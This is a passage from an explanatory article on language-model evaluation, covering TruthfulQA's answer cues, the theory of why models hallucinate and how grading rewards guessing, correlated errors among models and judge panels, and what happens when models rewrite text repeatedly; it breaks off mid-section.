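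The revised test still contained other clues to which answers were true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that is given an answer without its question and uses six features, such as length, hedging and negation. It identified answers in the revised test as true or false with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Negation was the most useful clue. 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, because the right response to a myth is often "No". A model that tends to deny things would therefore look more truthful than it is. Keeping only 476 of the 790 pairs reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2% and largely preserved the ranking of 14 models.

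In September 2026, the LLM Stats leaderboard listed TruthfulQA scores for only 18 models, 16 of which scored below 68.9%. These scores don't show that those models know less than the classifier, because the models had to answer the questions. Contamination is also a problem, because the questions have been public since 2021. The test's creators say that developers may use them, or questions inspired by them, to guide training. A high score may now show only that a model has learned to reject these myths.

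### Facts that appear only once

TruthfulQA covers falsehoods that people often repeat, but models also make errors about facts that hardly anyone mentions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

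They prove that errors like this can follow from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, even if the text contains no false statements. The proof compares writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of errors chosen at random. To use a language model as the judge, count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

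error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often they occur in real text. It is small if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Twice the judging error equals the share of valid text that falls below the threshold plus the share of possible errors that lie above it.
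2. Every error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|. The model therefore generates these errors at least as often as their share of all errors.
3. If some valid text falls below the threshold, a calibrated model must put about the same amount of probability there. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, so the rest belongs to errors.

Suppose a model must state one person's birthday and has no information about it. It gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error and is wrong on half of the test. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, when the model writes an answer. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

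Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model lacks the information it needs by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, a method Alan Turing devised. If 1,000 sentences each give someone's birthday and 200 of these people appear only once, the next such sentence has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to birthdays it hasn't seen, and nearly all the dates it gives for these people will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once. It should rarely be wrong about capital cities, which the text mentions repeatedly.

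The exact theorem is weaker for small collections. With N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, it holds with at least 99% probability that:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20%, |E| is 364 and δ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% for a billion examples and 8% for a million. It gives no useful minimum for 1,000 examples.

A model can make errors even when its input contains the answer. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which can spell out the word before answering, gets it right.

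Hallucination isn't inevitable. A program could avoid it by answering a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to all others. But that program would be a poor model of ordinary text, and pretraining aims to produce a good one.

### How grading rewards guesses

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly so that they answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because most tests reward it. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

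They propose a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining to answer scores 0. A model should then answer only if its probability of being correct, p, is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. If p is 60%, the model should decline, because the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. If p is 80%, it should answer, because the expected score is 0.2.

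OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns add up the score per 100 questions under different penalties:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

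Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores two points higher despite giving almost three times as many of them. A penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. But with a penalty of 1 point, a model that answered nothing would beat both, so a penalty can also reward not answering too much.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong film title. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues therefore want tests to state the penalty in each question (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). A good model would guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer more often as the penalty rises. Examiners could then compare models at several penalties.

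### SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Claude each answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions correctly when OpenAI introduced the test. Some of the reference answers turned out to be wrong, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 corrected and filtered questions. Models must answer these without search or other tools, because a model that can search is tested on how well it finds facts rather than how many it has stored. OpenAI reports that some models score close to 100% on the original test, presumably with web search.

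*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports both how many answers are right and what a model does when it doesn't know. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. At launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting shared the best accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. If partly correct answers are ignored, this works out as follows:

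| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |

The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, is essentially the last column. Only three leading models scored above zero at launch. Claude 4.5 Haiku had lower accuracy but also a low hallucination rate, so it may be a better choice for a system that can look up what the model doesn't know. These results are a year old, and developers have since released much stronger models.

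### Objections to the theory

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 proof does not cover popular myths, because it assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, and a myth can appear on thousands of web pages. They accept that such errors would raise the hallucination rate, but do not treat them formally. Their paper does at least define errors as falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala has no independent notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

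The claim about grading is also harder to establish than the mathematics. The review of benchmarks shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much hallucination this causes. GPT-5-thinking-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions and was slightly less accurate than o4-mini. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model with and without a penalty for wrong answers, then compare how often they guess.

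The theory explains some summary errors better than others. A model that adds a birthday to a summary may be guessing at a fact that appeared once or never in its training text. But if it wrongly writes that engineers replaced the support on Mill Bridge, rarity in the training text can't be the reason, because the correct fact was in the source. A summariser can also leave out a doubtful detail without having to write "I don't know".

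### Asking the same question twice

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce guessing in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined to give a final answer if it judged that the two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

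This check works best when wrong answers differ from one another. Two random guesses at a birthday agree about once in 365 tries, although in real guesses some dates, such as 1 January, probably come up more often than others. Imitative falsehoods are much harder to catch this way. GPT-3's answers to both wordings of the question gave a goldfish's memory as three seconds, so they would have passed the check.

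## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Repeating a question can't expose an error that a model makes every time. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without giving it the passages that contained the answers. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong option over 99% of the time. Asking another company's model helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

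Multiple-choice tests make it easy to measure whether models make the same mistakes. Suppose a question has k options, one of them correct. If two models both miss it and each picks at random among the wrong options, they pick the same one with probability 1/(k − 1). That is 33% with four options and 11% with ten.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared this baseline with answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts freely downloadable models. They counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

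| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, measured average | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs of models above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

Errors also correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

When two models both answered a question wrongly, sharing a developer made them about 2 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer on HELM and 7 points more likely on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture added another 8. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a developer. The regression estimate is that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than two average models. Choosing the best model from each of two companies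 is therefore a poor way to get independent errors.

Bradley examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 questions, most with ten options. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong. If each model had picked at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most common wrong answer to a question. The actual share varied across the 160 questions, spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

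Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) report an even higher figure in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions, and the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chance agreement may be higher than the 33% suggested by three wrong options. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, five models picking among the wrong options at random would average 56%, which is still far below 87%.

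### Wrong answer keys and tempting options

Some of the answers counted as shared mistakes are correct. On seven of Bradley's 160 questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bad keys probably explain a much smaller share of the shared mistakes on the other 153 questions, where the models agreed less.

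Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, use agreement between models to look for faulty answer keys. On 134 of 1,500 questions about images, every readable answer from their three models was the same option, which differed from the key. They treat these questions only as candidates for human review, because models also share real errors. When two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% after the researchers shuffled answers between questions. Shuffling preserved any preference for a particular letter, such as A, so that preference can't explain the gap.

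Some wrong options are also tempting because test writers design them to look right. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) found that models choose some of the same wrong options as people. The models' answers identified the wrong option most popular with human test-takers on 54% of questions, compared with 35% by chance. Tempting options and incorrect answer keys may also explain part of the effect of accuracy, since questions with either probably make up a larger share of the few that a strong model misses.

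Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the usual baselines are too simple. Two students can both fail the hardest exam questions without copying from each other. The paper's alternative baseline, borrowed from research on exams, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option, so it accounts for tempting wrong answers. With this baseline, most of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and some became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some remained, and models clustered by developer and model family rather than by subject.

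However, the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers, so if every model has the same misconception, the question just looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them seemed to vanish, and it returned as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They therefore leave open whether the HELM models err independently once difficulty is taken into account.

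Two models may agree on an answer that the answer key marks wrong. For someone using one model to check the other, the reason they agree matters mainly if the key is wrong, because then their agreement was justified. If both models instead accept a tempting falsehood, the check will miss it whether they learned it from the same web pages, as with imitative falsehoods, or just found the same question hard.

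### When two checkers accept the same false claim

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two checkers wrongly accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept:

joint rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The joint rate can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

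Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. With independent errors, both accept 10% × 5% = 0.5%. If the better checker's errors are all errors of the other one too, both accept 5%, ten times as many. For 1,000 false claims:

| Correlation | Accepted by both | Better checker's 50 errors that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.26 | 22 | 28 |
| 0.36 | 29 | 21 |
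| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 50 | 0 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle values, which are averages for pairs of models from different families (0.26) and from the same family (0.36). They tested 15 freely downloadable models from five families on true and false statements. For this comparison they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

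In the table, switching to a checker from a different model family reduces the false claims that get past both checkers from 29 to 22. The measured benefit was smaller: the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, this joint rate was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, even though the correlation was lower across families. These probes wrongly accepted roughly a fifth of false claims, so eliminating the correlation between two checkers' errors would still leave about 4% of false claims accepted by both.

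Joint rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters much more than whether they belong to different families. Accuracy is usually the better criterion. In the example, halving the weaker checker's error rate to 5% would reduce the shared errors from 29 to 20, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

Measuring the joint rate normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues got a minimum without that knowledge by also testing the opposite of each claim. A checker that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two checkers both do this, they share an error. The method misses cases where both accept the false statement and reject the true one. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method detected 30 to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending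 on the dataset.

Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each developer as a judge and counted an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. Each judge's scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as right.

### Panels and majority votes

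Adding more models and taking a majority vote works very well if their errors are independent. If 15 such models are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote would be right on about 98% of questions. The models in the Colombian law test averaged 75%, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%.

The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and identifying the best model requires questions with known answers. Manrique and colleagues report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answers but voting can't recover them. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

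Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on a task close to faithfulness checking. Each judged whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

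The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of models agreed with the human majority on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member agreed on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

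All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the wrong verdicts may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity isn't the main cause, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

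Agreement can be more reliable on ordinary faithfulness checks. When two models in Hobbs and Hinson's test confidently agreed that a source supported a claim, they were wrong only 1.3% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) calculated that 21 judges of product data were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

Voting works best when a question has many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different families solve 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer. On 30 of those problems, taking one model's most common answer gave 37% accuracy, while using the panel to choose among 12 of that model's solutions gave 57%.

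On MMLU-Pro, the four models all chose the same wrong option on 14.3% of questions. Liu argues that a limited set of options forces wrong answers to coincide. That can't be the whole reason, because four models guessing at random among nine wrong options would all match only about once in 730 tries. The panel's accuracy there was just 46%, surprisingly low for models this strong, so grading errors may have contributed.

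Models can have few errors in common and still share more than chance would explain. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes failures as often specific to one model, partly because three Llama models all missed only 14 of the 105 TriviaQA questions that at least one of them missed. But the models missed about 52 questions each on average. If errors at that rate were independent, we would expect all three models to miss fewer than one of the same questions in a test of 500.

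### Summaries and other free text

In free text, researchers first have to decide when two errors count as the same. Jo and colleagues add that it is unclear what baseline would suit such text.

Invented names are the easiest mistakes to compare across models. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined Rust code that referred to things that don't exist. Of the invented module references, 55% appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of the other invented items. Two models are unlikely to invent the same name by chance, although naming conventions make some inventions much more likely than others.

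For summaries, the evidence is mostly indirect. *UniSumEval* (2024) selected 25 of every 200 source texts as "hallucinogenic", meaning that they could lead even the strongest models of the time to add unsupported material. This suggests that some documents are hard for many models, but two models can fail on the same document in different ways. In the science summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied, several models tended to make the same kind of error, broadening the conclusions, but at widely varying rates. FaithJudge became more accurate when it was given the errors that other models had made in summarising the same passage. The errors may recur across models, or the examples may only have shown FaithJudge how strict the annotators were.

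More is known about shared errors among the models used as checkers. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed a number or a name in true claims and gave the altered claims to three small judge models. They first measured shared errors on false claims that GPT-4o could detect. Without a reference text, all three judges accepted the same 15.9% of claims with a changed number, three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For changed names, the figure was 3.1%, or 18 times the expected rate. With a trusted reference text, the three judges never all accepted the same false claim.

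The same happened with 190 false scientific claims. All three judges accepted ten of them without a reference and none with one, although pairs of judges still shared some errors. This is encouraging for summaries, where the checker always has the source document. But a reference directly contradicts a changed number or name, which makes the error fairly easy to catch. Kohli's judges also saw both sentences and still made many of the same errors on subtler relationships. A reference can also distract judges from other faults. By majority vote, Zhou and Lin's judges accepted 1.3% of self-contradictory claims without a reference and 13.8% with one.

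To test directly whether models make the same mistakes in summaries, researchers could give several models the same documents, have people describe each error, and count how often two models make the same false statement. They could start with FaithBench, which already has marked errors in ten models' summaries of each passage. Its passages are unusually difficult, so researchers would also need a random sample of ordinary documents.

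## Repeated rewriting: convergence or random drift in wording and tone

A model's habits can have a larger effect when its output becomes the input for another round, as when one assistant polishes an email that another drafted. Researchers study such cases with chains, in which a model rewrites a text and then keeps rewriting the result. The wording and tone might settle into a particular form or keep changing with no preferred direction.

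### Telling a pull from a random walk

Suppose a text has 50 words and each rewriting changes its length by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 words. If additions and cuts are equally likely at every length, the length follows a random walk, and after t rewritings its standard deviation across many chains is 5√t words.

Now suppose the model also favours texts of 50 words, and each rewriting closes a fifth of the gap on average:

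next length = 50 + 0.8 × (current length − 50) + random change

A text of 100 words then shrinks to about 90, 82 and 76 words over three rewrites. The spread across chains now levels off at 5/√(1 − 0.8²), or 8.3 words, because the pull cancels part of each earlier change.

| Rewritings | Spread in a random walk | Spread with a pull towards 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 words | 5 words |
| 4 | 10 words | 7.6 words |
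| 25 | 25 words | 8.3 words |
| 100 | 50 words | 8.3 words |

If every chain of rewrites starts at 50 words, the average length stays at 50 under both convergence and random drift, so it can't distinguish them. It helps to measure whether the changes within a chain get smaller, whether chains from different starts end in the same place, and whether the current text predicts the direction of the next change. No single measurement is enough, because a chain can also stop close to its own start or alternate between two texts.

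| | Do steps shrink? | Do different starts end together? | Is the direction predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | No | No | No |
| Pull towards a shared value | Yes, down to the level of the random changes | Yes | Yes, towards that value |
| Each chain stops near its own start | Yes | No | Only towards the nearby stopping point |
| Two-step cycle | No | Not necessarily | Yes, back to the version before last |

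The easiest sign of convergence to measure is that each revision changes less text than the one before. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. The prompt asked for clearer and more concise writing that kept every claim and number. According to their fitted curve, the first revision changed about 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0% and the third 1.6%, after which the changes levelled off at about 0.7%.

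These figures fit the third row of the table better than the second. Even if no revision undid an earlier one, ten revisions would change only about 17% of an abstract, so the 50 abstracts, which covered different subjects, remained distinct. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a "model-preferred" equilibrium, but the wording of each final abstract depended mostly on the original. The style may have moved towards a common standard. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared versions of ten of the abstracts and preferred the final version every time. It gave the final versions an average of 5.0 out of 5 for scientific style, compared with 3.5 for the originals.

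The abstracts were also less stable than the headline figure suggests. At the default temperature, 94% went through at least one revision that changed nothing, which Wu and colleagues count as reaching an exact fixed point. But the tenth revision left only 56% unchanged, so at least 38% had reached a fixed point and later changed again. At temperature 0, which makes the model's choices nearly deterministic, 100% reached a fixed point and the tenth revision left 92% unchanged.

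### Every finite chain settles somewhere

If a model is given only its instructions and the latest version of a text for each rewrite, the sequence of versions is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next version depend only on the current one. Each state of the chain is a complete text. If the length of the texts is limited, there are finitely many states, and every Markov chain with finitely many states eventually enters a recurrent set, a group of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves.

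Saying that a chain of bounded texts "converges" in this sense is therefore uninformative, because the recurrent set could be one sentence or billions. The useful questions are how soon the chain reaches that set, how small the set is, and whether the set depends on the starting text.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, illustrate the theory with just two states. Applied to rewriting, these could be two wordings of a sentence, A and B. Let a be the probability that a rewriting turns A into B, and b the probability that it turns B into A. Then:

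long-run share of A = b / (a + b)

influence of the start after n rewritings = (1 − a − b)ⁿ

The second quantity is the difference that starting from A instead of B makes to the probability of finding A after n rewritings.

| a | b | Long-run share of A | Influence of the start after 50 rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% | Practically none |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 36% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% or 100%, depending on the start | 100% |
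| 1 | 1 | 50%, in strict alternation | 100% |

In the second row, the starting point eventually stops mattering, but an experiment with 50 rewritings would still find that it has a large effect. Real chains could behave the same way. When software picks words at random, a model may have a tiny chance of getting from any text to any other. All texts would then belong to one enormous recurrent set, and the starting text would stop mattering only after far more rewritings than anyone could run.

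### Chains of learners

Griffiths and Kalish wanted to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. In their model, a learner hears some sentences, infers a language and produces sentences for the next learner. Each learner has a prior, the probability it gives to each language before hearing anything, and uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a posterior, the probability after hearing the data:

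P(language | data) = P(data | language) × P(language) / P(data)

They proved that if every learner picks a language at random according to its posterior, the share of learners with each language converges to the prior. The core of the proof is short. If one generation's languages already follow the prior, the data they produce follow P(data), and the next generation's languages have the distribution

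Σ P(language | data) × P(data) = P(language)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself. Other distributions move towards it, as long as learners can get from any language to any other. The first speaker's sentences enter the chain once, while the prior affects every generation.

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable language. Suppose two languages agree on half of all sentences, the prior gives the first language 60%, and speakers make errors 5% of the time. Learners who choose each language in proportion to its probability end up with the first 60% of the time, but learners who always choose the more probable one end up with it 95% of the time. Any prior between 50% and 95% would give the same result. Repeatedly choosing the most probable option can thus make a mildly preferred option nearly universal.

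In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the theory to GPT-4. They ran 100 chains per experiment, on questions such as how long a person will live, and treated the endpoints as the model's prior. This method assumes that a model responds to a prompt as if by Bayesian inference with random choice.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show how that reading can fail. In one task, a model learns how many of ten coin tosses came up heads and predicts the number of heads in 100 tosses. A program then simulates ten new tosses at the predicted rate and gives the model the result for its next prediction. A model with no preference would repeat the proportion it was given, predicting 30 heads in 100 after seeing 3 in 10. The average across chains stays the same, but chance eventually produces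 ten heads or ten tails in each chain, and the chain can't leave either state. From a start of 3 heads, 30% of chains end with all heads and 70% with all tails.

These endpoints come from random drift with no preferred direction, although they look like a strong preference for extreme coins. To distinguish drift from preference, Cui and Yu varied the starting point. GPT-4o-mini's endpoints shifted with the starting point, much as they would for the model with no preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions clustered around half heads regardless of the starting point, which is evidence of a real preference.

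GPT-4o complicates the test because its chains ended with all heads wherever they started. It avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only possible endpoint. A shared endpoint can result from one small asymmetry in a long process, so this one doesn't show that GPT-4o expects coins to land on heads. One-way changes also occur in rewriting, since a model that sees only the latest version may be unable to restore a detail that an earlier version dropped.

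### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested how much the starting text matters in chains of 50 steps. They used 20 texts written by people: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. They asked each of six models to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of text, model and task, for a total of 1,800.

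Software scored every version on four properties: toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, model and task, the researchers fitted a straight line to the starting and final scores:

final score = I + s × starting score

If s is 1 and I is 0, texts keep their starting scores on average, as in a random walk. If s is 0, the starting score has no effect on the predicted outcome. For values in between, the researchers imagined using each final text to start another 50-step chain, and applied the same line again. The score then approaches the value that the line leaves unchanged:

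position of the attractor = I / (1 − s)

strength of the attractor = 1 − s

Suppose the line's intercept I is 20 and its slope s is 0.6. The attractor is then at 20/(1 − 0.6) = 50 and has a strength of 0.4, meaning that each application of the line removes 40% of the remaining distance from 50. A text that starts at 100 goes to 80, then 68, then 60.8. But each application covers a whole 50-step chain, so 60.8 is a prediction for step 150, and the experiment stopped at step 50. As a partial check, Perez and colleagues fitted lines to the first ten steps and judged by eye that the predicted positions matched the results at step 50.

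The attractor's estimated position is also unreliable when the pull toward it is weak. With I at 5, the attractor is at 50 if s is 0.9 and at 100 if s is 0.95, and 20 starting texts may be too few to tell which is right.

Every combination of model, task and property had a slope between −1 and 1, so by this definition every one had an attractor. That is a low bar, because a slope of 0.99 would also qualify. The differences in strength are more informative:

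- Continuing a text produced stronger attractors than writing one inspired by it, and rephrasing produced the weakest. The estimated gap in strength between continuing and rephrasing was 0.22 to 0.42.
- Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. It fell quickly to almost zero.
- Length had no common direction. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral.

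One starting text was an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. It called the recipient an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer still ended the friendship and complained of arrogance, but in the tone of a polite letter. The "continue" chain ended as a tribute to a dead friend, with the line "You may be gone, but you will never be forgotten." The "inspired by" chain ended with advice on forming genuine connections.

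The task explains part of that last result. A model that continues a text outputs only the new passage, so from the second step onwards no model in the chain sees the original. To separate the effect of freedom from other differences between the tasks, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B for new versions with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again produced stronger attractors, except for length.

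### Why the spread of endpoints matters

A slope near zero shows that the starting score no longer predicts the final score, but the final scores may still be far apart. The slope can be 0 and the attractor can be at 50 whether all chains end between 48 and 52 or end anywhere from 0 to 100 regardless of the start. A report of an attractor should therefore include the spread of the final scores.

For both Llama models, the positivity scores gathered around two separate values. A single line fitted to such data can place the "attractor" between the two groups, where few texts end up. The evidence for a shared endpoint is much stronger for toxicity, where the final scores formed one narrow peak near zero.

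A slope below 1 can also appear without any lasting pull. Perez and colleagues chose starting texts to cover the full range of each score, and some of the extreme scores probably depended on a few unusual words. One rephrasing could replace those words and bring the score closer to average, even if later steps moved it in no consistent direction. So the researchers also compared scores after one step with scores after many. In most cases the distribution kept changing after the first step, though less often for rephrasing than for the two freer tasks.

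The ranking of two models can reverse over repeated steps. When the task was to write a text inspired by the previous one, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Chains that alternated between the two models often, but not always, ended between the endpoints of the single-model chains, so measuring each model alone isn't enough to predict the result of a mixed chain.

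Some changes were sudden. In one chain about making Chinese chess accessible, Mistral 7B went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step. By step 45 it was writing little except hashtags with short descriptions. The researchers removed these hashtags before the main analysis. A smooth line from start to finish doesn't show such a jump, so individual chains are worth reading as well.

### Two-step cycles

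The wording may keep changing even when the tone stays the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row and found that each version tended to resemble the version two steps earlier. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, "serves as a safeguard to prevent" domination by the majority. The next version had "acts as a protection to stop", and the one after that returned to "serves as a safeguard to prevent".

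Wang and colleagues measured this with a periodicity score, which is 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two steps apart. Edit distance is the share of the text that must change to turn one version into the other. For English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. The researchers describe the cycle as particularly strong in the larger Qwen2.5 72B.

Versions two steps apart were more alike than consecutive versions, and charts of the distances between all pairs of versions show this alternating pattern for every model. The pattern is better evidence of a cycle than a high score alone, because a text that never changed would score 1.

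The two-step cycle probably arises because a rewrite can undo the one before it. The prompt asks for different wording, so the model has to change version A, and version B may be the most likely alternative. When the model then has to change B, A is again a likely choice. The cycle grew to three steps when the researchers gave the model both the current and previous versions and asked for a text that differed from both, which supports this explanation.

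Most attempts to disrupt the cycles failed. The cycles continued when four models took turns, when the prompt changed at random between four wordings, and when the researchers replaced 5% of the words with synonyms after each step. Repeatedly polishing text and translating it back and forth also produced strong cycles, with scores of 0.86 and 0.87 on paragraphs.

Wu and colleagues suggest ending the revisions once the changes stay very small. This rule would fail if the revisions entered a cycle. When the text alternates between two versions, for example, the changes can stay large indefinitely. Software would detect this alternation if it also compared each version with the one two revisions earlier.

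### New sentences after 500 rounds

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, got a different result when models chose their words at random. They took 150 opening sentences from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) and had four models rephrase them 50 times. They compared greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

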